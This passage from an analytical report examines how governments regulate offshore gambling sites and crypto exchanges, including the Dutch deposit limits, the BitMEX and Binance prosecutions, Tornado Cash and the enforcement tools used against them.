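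Ontario took a more permissive approach. In April 2022 it opened its market to any operator that met its standards, took about 20% of revenue and set no general deposit limit. Before the change, officials estimated that about 70% of Ontario's online gambling took place on unregulated sites. In annual surveys since then, roughly 84% to 86% of online gamblers have reported using a regulated site. This is a large improvement, though the estimate measured the share of gambling, while the surveys count gamblers, including those who also use unregulated sites.

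Ontario succeeded partly because it licensed the offshore venues. Many sites that had served the province without a licence applied for one, so their customers could stay with a brand they already knew. In November 2014, Britain similarly began to require a British licence from any operator with customers in Great Britain, wherever the operator was based. A 15% tax also applied based on the customer's location. Companies in Gibraltar could stay there but could no longer avoid British rules by doing so, and most of the large ones took a licence. Established firms were willing to accept the terms in both places, so few customers had to choose between their usual site and a licensed one.

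In April 2026 Britain raised its duty on online casino revenue from 21% to 40%, slightly above the Dutch rate, which will test whether gamblers stay with licensed sites when taxes rise. The government's independent forecaster expected changes in behaviour, including some movement to illegal sites, to reduce the revenue from the gambling tax rises by about a third. The new rate has applied for only eight months, and the recent rise in VPN use has made the data harder to interpret. The Dutch experience suggests that tax revenue may fall short of expectations before there is clear evidence that gamblers are moving offshore.

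### Australia's website blocks

Australia licenses online sports betting but bans online casinos from serving its residents. Since November 2019 its communications regulator has asked internet providers to block illegal gambling sites. Providers had blocked more than 1,000 by 2025, and the regulator reported that more than 220 illegal services had left the market since stronger enforcement began in 2017.

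These numbers measure the regulator's work, but not how much less Australians gamble offshore. An operator can copy a blocked site to a new address within hours, and the total rises again when the regulator blocks the copy. Users can also get past many blocks with a VPN or a change of settings. A service's withdrawal from Australia is better evidence, because it means the operator has decided that Australian customers are no longer worth the trouble, but those customers can still move to another offshore casino.

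Blocking raises friction (*F*), but offshore sites have a very high value (*V*) for Australian casino players because no licensed site may offer them an online casino. A block probably deters people who come across a site by chance more than it deters committed players. The same block might work better in Sweden or Ontario, where blocked customers can use a licensed online casino instead.

### Does a lower licensed share mean more harm?

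Licensed operators often argue that stricter rules push gamblers to the black market. The Dutch figures on heavy losses fit this argument, since the gamblers most affected by a €700 limit also have the most to gain by leaving licensed sites. *KSA Chairman* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Michel Groothuizen, the chairman of the Dutch regulator, has called it "naïve" to think that a national regulator can beat a cross-border black market.

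The licensed share of gambling can fall even when gambling as a whole falls. Total losses equal licensed losses divided by the licensed share, so they fall whenever licensed losses shrink by a larger proportion than the licensed share does.

Dutch licensed revenue fell by 18.5% in 2025, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Factsheet jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The licensed share averaged about 54.5% that year, according to estimates from April 2026. Together, these figures imply that players' total losses on licensed and offshore sites fell unless the licensed share in 2024 was above 67% (54.5 divided by 0.815). Evans puts the 2024 share at 54% and Chambers at about 50%. A drop from 67% would also be hard to reconcile with the slow decline that the regulator describes. Dutch players therefore probably lost less online in 2025 than in 2024, even counting offshore sites. The new rules do not explain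 the whole fall, because the European football championship had raised revenue in 2024.

The average loss per licensed player also fell, from €160 a month in the first half of 2024 to €124 in the second half of 2025. Some of this fall may be due to heavy gamblers moving offshore, which lowers the licensed average even if nobody gambles less. The share of licensed revenue from accounts that lose more than €1,000 a month has also fallen since the limits began, but this could mean that these gamblers cut back, spread their losses over several accounts or left the licensed sites.

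Surveys of problem gambling are less encouraging. The research firm Ipsos found that 9% of Dutch online gamblers were at high risk in spring 2025, the same as a year earlier, while the share at moderate risk rose from 9% to 11%. The limits had been in force for only about half a year, so this is weak evidence that they failed. The share of Dutch people who gamble was 66% in 2026, the same as in 2024 (Mertens, 2026, *WODC ziet gokdeelname teruglopen naar niveau van 2024*).

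A limit can also increase harm without changing total losses. Suppose it saves each of 800,000 licensed players €36 a month, the fall in the Dutch average, for a total of about €29 million. If it also caused 50,000 offshore users to lose an extra €580 a month each, total losses would stay about the same. Total harm would probably rise, because losing another €580 does much more damage to someone already losing €1,780 than losing €36 does to an occasional bettor. The offshore users would also be on sites that ignore deposit limits and the national self-exclusion register, which had more than 111,000 people on it in January 2026.

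The industry is right that strict rules can push the people who most need protection off licensed sites, but a falling licensed share does not prove that the rules did more harm than good. To settle the question, regulators would need to follow the same heavy gamblers across licensed and offshore sites before and after a limit. The Dutch panel is far too small for this. In a 2026 letter published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government nevertheless set out plans for further protections for online gamblers, especially young adults, and said action against illegal sites was equally urgent.

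## What happened to offshore crypto exchanges, and to services with no operator?

BitMEX and Binance, two of the largest offshore crypto exchanges, said they would exclude Americans but then helped some of them stay. Both later pleaded guilty to US crimes, and Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Binance is still the world's largest crypto exchange, and there is little sign that the cases moved much trading to licensed US venues. Governments have found it even harder to control services that run as computer code with no company in charge.

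Customers of these exchanges trade cryptocurrencies or derivatives on their prices. They can deposit cryptocurrency directly, as Polymarket's customers did, so no bank needs to handle the payment. The kind of payment blocking Congress used against poker sites could therefore stop far fewer deposits.

### BitMEX's one-time check

BitMEX opened in November 2014, selling derivatives on the price of bitcoin. Its parent company was registered in the Seychelles but never had an employee there, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2020). About half of BitMEX's staff worked in the US, including at least 56 people in San Francisco. Customers signed up with an email address, and BitMEX advertised that this took less than 30 seconds. Someone with $10,000 in an account could borrow enough to take a $1 million position. American traders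 could sign up more easily than at a licensed exchange and buy a product that no licensed exchange sold.

In September 2015 the CFTC said it regarded cryptocurrencies as commodities. BitMEX's founders understood that they would have to check identities if they served Americans, so they announced that they were leaving the US market. They added a geoblock, but it checked each customer's internet address only once, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Information* (2024). A customer who passed that check with a VPN could then trade from an American address. BitMEX also had an internal rule against access from restricted countries, but until about autumn 2018 it exempted American addresses, and only those.

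Prosecutors called these controls "a sham" in their sentencing memo, *United States v. Arthur Hayes* (U.S. Government, 2022). BitMEX had made no effort to remove its existing American customers. If it closed an American's account, the same person could open another with the same email address. In July 2017, almost two years after BitMEX had supposedly left the US, an employee told Hayes, the chief executive, that the US was still the top country for visits and daily active users.

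Ben Delo, another BitMEX founder, let an American keep trading because the customer was "famous in Bitcoin", and changed the customer's recorded country, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founders of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty to Bank Secrecy Act Violations*. The CFTC described a similar case, possibly the same one, in which Delo relabelled an American customer as Canadian. That customer had brought in 1,336 accounts through BitMEX's referral scheme.

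Hayes argued that BitMEX had turned away many Americans, that some visitors who appeared to be American were Chinese customers using VPNs, and that blocking VPNs was technically impossible. Prosecutors replied that the company's reports listed China separately, and that Netflix was already restricting VPNs in 2015. Hayes was probably right that no exchange could block every VPN, but that doesn't explain why BitMEX ran its check only once, or why it exempted American addresses from a rule it applied to other countries.

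Prosecutors attributed at least $155 million of BitMEX's revenue between September 2015 and September 2020 to US sources, according to FX News Group's *US Govt asks Court to impose $417M fine on BitMEX*. Baker McKenzie's *BitMEX Fined Additional $100 Million for Flouting U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws* (2025) reports that the judge accepted an estimate that about 11% of users were American. The US revenue was about 12% of the $1.3 billion total. The true share may be higher, since an exchange that doesn't check identities will count some VPN users as foreigners.

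### How Binance kept its largest American customers

Binance opened in 2017 and had no geoblock for two years. In 2019 it set up a separate exchange for Americans, Binance.US, and said it would block them from the main one. At first, visitors with American internet addresses could get past the block by stating that they were not US persons. Until January 2021, Binance accepted this answer even when its own records contradicted it. These details come from FinCEN's *Consent Order* (2023), Binance's settlement with the US Treasury's financial crimes agency.

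Binance cared most about its "VIP" customers, such as trading firms, which brought in at least two-thirds of its trading revenue in 2019. Its managers began with the 22 most active American VIPs. If a firm had already submitted American documents, Binance staff privately asked for new ones from an offshore company. If only a customer's internet address showed that they were American, staff encouraged them to use a VPN. The chief compliance officer summed up the policy in February 2020: "On the surface we cannot be seen to have US users". Later that year a senior manager had the country code for American customers changed from "US" to "UNKWN" in an internal database. The next monthly report listed no American users, and the "unknown" share was about as large as the American share had been.

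Over 1 million Americans used Binance's main exchange between 2017 and 2022. American VIPs at times paid 15 to 20% of its transaction fees, and in October 2020 one of them accounted for 12% of its trading volume. These percentages probably understate what Americans were worth to Binance. Large trading firms constantly offer to buy and sell, which lets other customers trade quickly at a good price, and some of those customers might have left if the American firms had gone. PartyGaming had the same problem after it excluded American poker players.

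An identity check would have caught much of this, but for years Binance, like BitMEX, asked most customers only for an email address. In August 2021 it began requiring identity documents from all customers, but it let existing ones trade without them until May 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, knew that identity checks would deter some customers. He told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

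### Guilty pleas, monitors and pardons

The CFTC and federal prosecutors both acted against BitMEX in October 2020. In August 2021 the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle the civil case, and the CFTC (2021) warned other crypto platforms that they must register if they do business in the US. Hayes, Delo and the third founder, Samuel Reed, pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to pay $10 million each. Prosecutors wanted Hayes to serve more than a year in prison, but the judge imposed six months of home detention. The company pleaded guilty in July 2024. Prosecutors asked for a $417 million fine, but the court imposed $100 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Fined $100 Million for Violating Bank Secrecy Act*).

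Binance and Zhao pleaded guilty in November 2023. Binance's $4.3 billion criminal penalty partly overlaps with what it owed other agencies, including $3.4 billion to FinCEN and $969 million to OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, under the *Settlement Agreement* (2023), so the total is less than the sum of these figures. The sanctions violations followed from Binance's failure to exclude Americans. Its software matched buyers and sellers automatically, which produced $898 million of trades between Americans and people in Iran.

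| | BitMEX | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| American users | about 11% of the total | over 1 million |
| American share of business | about 12% of revenue | 15–20% of fees at times, from VIPs alone |
| Earnings from Americans | at least $155 million (revenue) | over $1.6 billion (profit) |
| Penalties on the company | $200 million | $4.3 billion |
| Penalties divided by earnings | 1.3 | 2.7 |

A company that cared only about money would weigh its profits from breaking the law against the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. If Binance had expected a penalty of 2.7 times its American profits, breaking the law would have been profitable on average as long as the chance of punishment was below about 37%. For BitMEX the threshold was about 77% based on revenue, and it would be lower based on profit. These calculations leave out prison, legal fees and the years of growth that American customers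 made possible, but they suggest that even a record penalty may not deter a company that thinks it will probably escape punishment.

Binance also had to accept outside monitors, one for three years under its plea agreement and others for five years under its Treasury settlements. FinCEN required its "complete exit" from the US. These conditions provided a continuing test of whether Americans were gaining access, which Polymarket's 2022 settlement lacked.

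Zhao served four months in prison in 2024. President Trump pardoned the BitMEX founders and the company itself in March 2025, about ten weeks after the company's sentencing, and pardoned Zhao that October. Supporters of the pardons saw the prosecutions as part of a campaign against crypto by the previous administration. Critics pointed to business links between Binance and the Trump family's crypto company. The pardons lower the penalty that the next offshore founder will expect, although they cannot undo what the defendants had already paid or served.

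Zhao's pardon did not end Binance's own obligations. The company was still under a court-ordered monitor in September 2026, according to *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026). By then, federal prosecutors in Manhattan were seeking to forfeit $61 million that they believed came from black-market sales of Iranian oil. The Justice Department was also reviewing whether Binance had kept to the 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. Prosecutors had not accused the company or its staff of any new wrongdoing. Senate Democrats had also asked how the government was overseeing Binance, citing reports of Iranian sanctions evasion and of the company's ties to the administration (Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*).

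### Did trading move to licensed exchanges?

Some offshore exchanges lost market share, but it is hard to attribute this to the prosecutions. BitMEX lost its lead in crypto derivatives around the time of the charges, but the exchange that gained the most was Binance, which was also offshore and also served Americans unlawfully.

Binance's share of trading in cryptocurrencies themselves then fell from over half at the start of 2023 to about a third by the autumn, the data firm CCData estimated. The CFTC had sued Binance on 27 March, according to the CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief*. But Binance also ended a popular offer of free trading that month, and much of the business it lost went to other offshore exchanges. Its share had stopped falling by the time it pleaded guilty, or soon after. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto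 Tied To Binance Heist*, which covered a later theft from the company, still described Binance as the world's largest crypto exchange.

The best evidence of a shift to licensed venues comes from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), a licensed US derivatives exchange. In November 2023, shortly before the guilty pleas, it overtook Binance in bitcoin futures, measured by the value of open contracts. Investment firms were then expecting US regulators to approve bitcoin funds. Those firms needed a licensed exchange anyway, so many were probably new customers rather than traders leaving Binance. Kalshi's growth looks similar, since it came largely from sports bettors who had never used Polymarket.

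Enforcement also hurt Binance.US, the exchange that Binance's American customers should have been able to turn to. After the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Binance.US in June 2023, the exchange lost its banking partners, stopped accepting dollar deposits and lost most of its trading. Regulators had reason to distrust it, because FinCEN had concluded that it was not really independent of the offshore exchange. The SEC dropped its case in May 2025.

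### How much offshore volume was real?

All these market shares depend on trading figures that exchanges report themselves. An unlicensed exchange can inflate its figures with wash trades, and has a reason to, because websites rank exchanges by volume and traders prefer busy ones.

Cong, Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, looked for statistical traces of this on 29 exchanges, using trades from the second half of 2019. They counted an exchange as regulated if it had a New York crypto licence, and used three tests:

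- In many natural sets of numbers, the first digit *d* appears with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), a pattern known as Benford's law. About 30% of trade sizes should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Invented trades often miss this pattern.
- People like round numbers, so real trades cluster at sizes such as 1 or 5 bitcoin. A program that generates fake trades has no such preference.
- Very large trades should become rarer at a steady rate as size increases, as they do in other financial markets.

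The regulated exchanges passed these tests, while many unregulated ones failed at least one. Cong and colleagues used the second pattern to estimate how much trading was fake. They measured how many unrounded trades normally accompany the round ones on regulated exchanges, and treated any excess on unregulated exchanges as wash trading. For example, if a regulated exchange has 150 unrounded trades for every 100 round ones and an unregulated exchange has 900, the excess is 750 out of 1,000 trades, or 75%. In the real data, estimated wash trading averaged over 70% of reported volume on unregulated exchanges, with lower rates on the large, well-known ones.

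The method assumes that the regulated exchanges have no fake trades and that honest traders behave alike everywhere. If an offshore exchange attracts more automated trading, which also produces unrounded trade sizes, the method will count some real trades as fake. Licensed exchanges have had some fake trading too. In 2021 the CFTC fined Coinbase, a licensed US exchange, $6.5 million in a case that included wash trades by a former employee. But three different tests found signs of fake trading offshore, and the 70% estimate would have to be far too high for the true share to be harmless.

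Fake trading on offshore exchanges can inflate estimates of how many customers a licensed market has lost. If offshore exchanges report $80 billion of trading and licensed ones report $20 billion, the licensed share appears to be 20%. But if 70% of the offshore figure is fake, only $24 billion is real, and the licensed share is about 45%.

### FTX's offshore and American customers

FTX ran two exchanges under one brand, as Polymarket does now. FTX.com, based in the Bahamas, served customers outside the US and offered high-risk derivatives. FTX US served Americans under state money-transmission licences and offered a narrower range of products. Both went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let a trading firm he owned spend billions of dollars of FTX.com customers' deposits. He is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

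Bankman-Fried insisted that FTX US was solvent. The managers who took over found a shortfall there too, though it was much smaller than the one at FTX.com. Customers of both exchanges waited more than two years for any money. By the end of September 2025, customers with large claims had received 95% of what they were owed at FTX US and 78% at FTX.com. That May, the offshore customers had received more, 72% compared with 54% at FTX US, so the gap partly reflects the timing of payments. Customers of either exchange with claims of up to $50,000 got about 120%, including interest.

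These percentages overstate how much customers recovered, because the bankruptcy court valued claims at November 2022 prices, when a bitcoin cost less than $17,000. A customer with ten bitcoins on FTX.com had a claim of about $169,000. By September 2025 the customer had received about $132,000, enough to buy 1.2 bitcoins at the price then of over $110,000.

State licences therefore gave FTX US customers only modest protection. Stricter licences protected customers much better. FTX US also owned LedgerX, a derivatives exchange registered with the CFTC, which had to keep customers' money separate. LedgerX stayed out of the bankruptcy with customer funds intact, and the estate sold it in 2023 for about $50 million. Japan had a similar rule, and FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their money from February 2023. A licence lowers customers' risk of loss only if it controls what the company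 does with their deposits, as players at Full Tilt, which was licensed in Alderney, had already found out.

### Ooki DAO and the token holders

Every exchange discussed so far had founders whom prosecutors could charge. Ooki DAO was an attempt to operate without them. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members vote with digital tokens on how to run a piece of software. Ooki DAO's software let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money and no identity check. The company that built and ran it, bZeroX, handed control to the token holders in August 2021. One founder told them that this would make the business "future-proof" against regulators.

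In September 2022 the CFTC fined bZeroX and its two founders $250,000 and sued the DAO. The DAO had no address, so the agency delivered the court papers through a help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Industry groups objected that a DAO is a technology and cannot be a defendant. Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco held that token holders who govern a business together can form an unincorporated association, and that the association can be sued. This legal category also covers clubs and other groups without a charter.

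Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542, stop trading and take down its website. The ruling shows that giving a business to its users does not put it outside the law, but it is a weaker precedent than it looks because the court heard no defence on the main charges and did not make any individual token holder pay. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger, who later dissented in Kalshi's case, had supported charging the founders but objected from the start to holding people liable because they had voted. She thought this would discourage responsible members from voting.

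### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash went further, because its core had no controls to hand over. It is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user sends a standard amount, such as 10 units of the cryptocurrency ether, to a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the same amount to a new account by proving mathematically that they hold a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. The pools are programs on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change them, so no one can switch them off, just as no one can recall the published weights of an open-weight AI model.

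The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, which made it a crime for Americans to use it. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. But that total was the service's entire volume, and much of it came from people who only wanted privacy.

Money flowing into the pools fell by about two-thirds in the first month, according to the data firm Chainalysis. The code still worked, but the website went offline, the software site GitHub removed the project, and law-abiding users had reason to leave. Use later recovered somewhat. Criminals, who had the least to fear from one more offence, never stopped using the pools. The sanctions raised *F* and *P* much more for ordinary users than for the hackers they were aimed at.

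In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had kept PredictIt open, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its power by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable code. The law lets the Treasury block foreigners' property, but the judges held that code is not property if nobody can own it, change it or exclude others from using it. They acknowledged that the ruling left a real gap and said Congress would have to fill it. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

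Prosecutors had meanwhile charged the people who wrote the software. A Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering in May 2024. A New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion, so prosecutors could try those again. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

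Storm argued that a developer who never holds users' money is not transmitting it. Prosecutors replied that Storm and the other founders ran the website most people used, profited from the service and knew that thieves relied on it. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without criminal intent is not a crime. He added that the department would not bring this licensing charge in new cases where the software is truly decentralised and never takes custody of users' assets. Developers can therefore still face prosecution for what they do beyond writing the code, and the pools keep running.

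### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run warehouses of specialised computers that compete to add transactions to the blockchain. Mining seems much easier to stop than software, because the warehouses use enough electricity for a power company to notice. In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities ordered miners to shut down.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates where mining takes place from the internet addresses of computers that connect to several large mining pools. Its figures for China's share of the world's computing power were:

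| Date | China's measured share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

Miners could not have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that some had kept working throughout, hiding their location with VPNs or similar services, and had then grown less careful. If so, the reported zero was mainly a measurement error. The pools in the sample also covered less than half of all mining, and their customers may not have been typical.

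The ban still had a large effect. The world's total mining power, which researchers can measure without knowing where the machines are, roughly halved by the start of July. It recovered by the end of the year as companies shipped equipment abroad and new operations opened. The US became the largest mining country, with 38% of the total in January 2022. So the ban pushed most miners out of China but reduced global mining only temporarily. The Chinese government also missed many sites, despite its strong control over the power grid and internet.

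### Bringing crypto derivatives back to the US

Since 2025 US regulators have put more effort into helping offshore exchanges serve Americans legally. In August 2025 the CFTC's staff reminded foreign exchanges that they could register as a "foreign board of trade", which lets them give Americans direct access without becoming a US exchange. This route already existed in 2020, when the CFTC accused BitMEX, as an alternative charge, of failing to use it. Caroline Pham, then the agency's acting chairman, presented the advice as a way to bring back trading that earlier enforcement had driven abroad.

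Applicants must show that their home regulator supervises them about as thoroughly as the CFTC would. The route therefore favours exchanges that already accept strict rules at home. An established exchange in London or Singapore might qualify easily, while a company registered in the Seychelles with no staff there would struggle.

Other companies have bought or built a US business. Crypto.com bought Nadex, the exchange that had once failed to get approval for election contracts. OKX, another large offshore exchange, pleaded guilty in February 2025 to serving Americans without a licence and agreed to pay more than $500 million. It opened a US exchange two months later, whereas PokerStars took almost four years after its settlement to return to the US.

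Many traders stayed offshore for the perpetual future, which BitMEX launched for bitcoin in May 2016. An ordinary future expires on a set date, when its price must match the underlying asset's. A perpetual never expires, so traders pay each other a regular fee to keep the two prices close. If the contract trades above the price of bitcoin, those betting on a rise pay those betting on a fall, which encourages selling. Perpetuals came to dominate offshore crypto trading, while Americans on licensed exchanges had only contracts that expired.

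Licensed exchanges began closing this gap in 2025. In July, for example, Coinbase introduced a contract that works like a perpetual but formally expires after five years. Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, said in January 2026 that the agency would work to bring perpetuals onshore. Some of the offshore product's appeal will be harder to match, because Coinbase's contract let customers take positions of up to ten times their deposit, while BitMEX allowed up to a hundred times.

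## Which enforcement tools reach an offshore operator?

A government can usually make rules for a foreign service that its residents use, but it can enforce them only against people, money and property within its reach. The tools that did the most damage to offshore venues targeted either something the operator needed from the country, such as access to its banks, or executives who could end up in its courts. Geoblocks and identity checks were much less effective when the operator running them wanted to keep the customers they were meant to exclude.

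### How far US law reaches abroad

International lawyers separate the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for American judges, describes enforcement as compelling people to comply or punishing them if they don't. The CFTC could declare that a company registered in the Seychelles had broken US law, but it could not send officers there to close the company.

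Countries often rely on the effects principle to regulate foreign conduct. The American Law Institute's wording, given in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, requires the conduct to have a substantial effect within the country's own territory. A foreign site that takes bets from thousands of Ohio residents should pass that test. But the principle also lets two countries treat the same business in opposite ways. For example, Alderney licensed Full Tilt's poker games while American prosecutors treated them as a crime. Gerber's *Beyond Balancing* traces more than half a century of serious international conflicts to claims of authority over foreign conduct.

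US courts presume that a statute covers only domestic conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Anello and Albert (2025), in *Second Circuit Gives U.S. Broad Jurisdiction Under Commodities Exchange Act*, quote the Supreme Court's summary that US law "does not rule the world". If a statute doesn't address foreign conduct, judges identify what it focuses on and ask whether that happened in the US. The Supreme Court decided in 2010 that one securities fraud law focuses on the transaction, so that law covers transactions in the US even if the fraud took place elsewhere, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Interprets Geographic Scope of the Commodity Exchange Act* explains.

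The CFTC says that event contracts are swaps, a type of derivative. Since 2010, Congress has explicitly applied the swap rules to activities abroad that have a "direct and significant" connection with activities in US commerce or effect on that commerce. The same clause covers conduct that breaks any rules the CFTC makes to prevent evasion, according to Clifford Chance's *Defending Against US Trading related Investigations and Litigations* (2021). The CFTC believes the clause does not require it to use this power fully (Regulatory Compliance Watch's *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and Certain Swap Requirements*).

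The first appeal to interpret the clause, *United States v. Phillips* (2025), was about currency trading. Neil Phillips, a British hedge fund manager, had bought an option that would pay his fund $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand. In December 2017 Phillips, who was in South Africa, told a banker in Singapore to keep selling dollars until that happened, which took $725 million and less than an hour. A New York jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction. The trading took place abroad, but a Morgan Stanley company in the US ultimately owed the $20 million, and JPMorgan had guaranteed the payment.

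Phillips argued that the clause covers only foreign conduct that threatens the whole US financial system. The judges replied that Congress had written two tests joined by "or", so meeting either is enough. The conduct must have a direct and significant connection with particular activities in the US, or a significant effect on US commerce as a whole, which is hard to prove. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026, according to *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal* (Lambert, 2026). The refusal leaves the judges' ruling in force but does not endorse their reasoning.

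An offshore exchange with American customers should be an easier case than Phillips, because the customers are in the US. For exchanges like BitMEX and Binance, the harder problem was getting hold of the company and its founders.

### Trades without Americans

US law has a weaker claim over an offshore venue's foreign customers. In May 2026 prosecutors and the CFTC accused Michele Spagnuolo, a Google employee living in Switzerland, of using inside information to make $1.2 million on Polymarket's international exchange. The contracts were about who would top Google's list of the year's most-searched people. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin (2026), in *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, point out that the exchange prohibits US traders and that the government has not alleged that he traded against any Americans.

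Prosecutors allege that a team based mainly in New York chose which contracts to list. Some of the computers that validate the trades are also in the US, but the trial judge in Phillips's case rejected the location of servers as a sufficient link. Goldstein and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Akin, think the government's best argument may be that Spagnuolo harmed Google, an American company, though no court has yet tested that theory.

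Leakage through the geoblock could help the prosecutors. If Americans did about 30% of the trading on the exchange, as Harry Crane estimated, some of them probably traded with Spagnuolo. That would be hard to prove because few Polymarket wallets reveal their owner's country. A geoblock that kept every American out would protect Americans but make it harder for US authorities to police the remaining trading.

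The clause also applies only to swaps. Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* notes that federal enforcement power depends on whether event contracts are swaps. A ruling that sports contracts are not swaps would strengthen the states' case against Kalshi, but it could deprive the CFTC of its clearest authority over the same contracts offshore.

Prosecutors can more easily pursue a user within their reach than an offshore operator. They accuse a US soldier, Van Dyke, of using a VPN to reach Polymarket's offshore exchange and betting about $34,000 on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He allegedly had classified knowledge of the operation to capture Maduro. The alleged profit was over $400,000, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026). The government argues that these contracts are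 "inherently economic" and therefore swaps (Tupikova, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, 2026). The charges are for insider trading, so they do little to deter Americans who use the exchange without secret information.

### Control through intermediaries

*Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), by the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, is the standard account of how governments control foreign websites. They argue that a government rarely needs to act against the site directly, because the site and its users depend on companies the government can regulate, such as internet providers, search engines and card networks. Users can work around restrictions on these companies, but most don't bother.

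In the book review *Enforcing Law Online*, Kerr (2007) summarises two of the book's examples. In 2000 a French judge ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi goods on its American site. Yahoo had property in France that the court could seize, so it removed the auctions. Sealand, an abandoned tower in the North Sea, had nothing for a court to seize. Its backers offered it as a haven for companies that wanted to escape regulation, but the project failed partly because nobody would cooperate with companies based there.

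A chokepoint is an intermediary that an offshore service needs and a government can reach. The best chokepoints are hard to replace. An offshore service can easily get a new web address, but there are only a few card networks. The best chokepoints also have more to lose from disobeying the government than from losing the service as a customer, as banks usually do.

The power to block payments is easy to misuse. Banks may refuse lawful payments to be safe, as the 2006 payments law encouraged them to do, and governments can pressure payment companies without going to court. In 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after staff of US lawmakers had pressed them to.

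Regulators can also reach an offshore operator through advertisers and the people they pay, though these are much easier to replace than banks. A proposed class action accuses Polymarket of paying influencers to fake winnings on video, and so getting around a settlement that barred it from advertising to Americans (Law360's *Polymarket Accused Of Using Fake Wins To Woo US Users*).

Kerr thought Goldsmith and Wu had chosen examples that suited their argument, and responded in a review with nine that pointed the other way. One was online gambling, where millions of Americans were using around 2,000 sites. Kerr suggested that a law's success depends on whom it targets, how much compliance it needs, who is ahead in the technology at the time, and whether enforcement is affordable and politically acceptable. Businesses are easier to control than individuals, and the general public is easier to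 control than a determined few. Kerr also warned that any verdict on enforcement holds only for the near term. Four years after the review, prosecutors closed the three largest poker sites to Americans.

Chokepoints can also weaken as people build around them. Ortiz Freuler (2025), in *Infrastructural power*, describes how governments bypass one another's chokepoints, for example by subsidising new network connections that avoid a point of control, or by creating smaller local ones. Cryptocurrency similarly let private firms take customers' deposits without a bank.

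### Seven tools compared

| Tool | What it acts on | Best case for it | Best case against it | How users or firms adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoblock | Where a visitor appears to be | It is cheap and turns away many casual visitors | It only estimates location, and the operator controls it | Users hid their location, and some operators left gaps on purpose |
| Identity check | Who the customer is | It can expose a customer whose VPN hides their location | It costs honest customers time and privacy, and the operator can ignore the result | Large customers signed up through foreign companies, and others chose sites without checks |
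| Payment blocking | Banks and card networks | It works without the operator's cooperation | It stops some lawful payments and misses most crypto | Firms disguised payments or took crypto |
| Website blocking | Internet providers | It stops people who reach a site by accident | Copies of a site appear within hours | Operators changed addresses, and users turned to VPNs |
| App-store removal | Apple and Google | Two companies control most app downloads | The service may still work in a browser | Some firms registered with the government, and users could switch to the website |
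| Prosecution of executives | Founders and managers | It can close a large operator within days | It needs an arrest or a settlement, and cannot switch off code that runs without an operator | Firms hid their local customers, settled or changed owners |
| Competitive licensed product | The customer's reason to leave | It needs no cooperation from anyone offshore | It may enlarge the market, and cannot offer what the state forbids | Many new customers chose it, while some heavy users kept using offshore sites |

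Geoblocks and identity checks depend on the offshore operator to apply them, so they usually achieve little unless a government has other leverage over the company. Goldsmith and Wu reported that location services could identify a visitor's country with up to 99% accuracy, but determined users could evade them fairly easily. The BitMEX and Binance cases showed that the operator could be a weaker point than the technology. Outside monitors, like those Binance had to accept, make geoblocks and identity checks more credible.

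Criminal charges had the strongest effects, but prosecutors usually combined them with other tools. In the 2011 poker case, they charged executives, seized domain names and froze bank accounts at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which of these closed the sites. Payment blocking also deserves less credit for the effects of the 2006 law than it might seem, because the publicly listed companies left the US market before banks had to block any payments.

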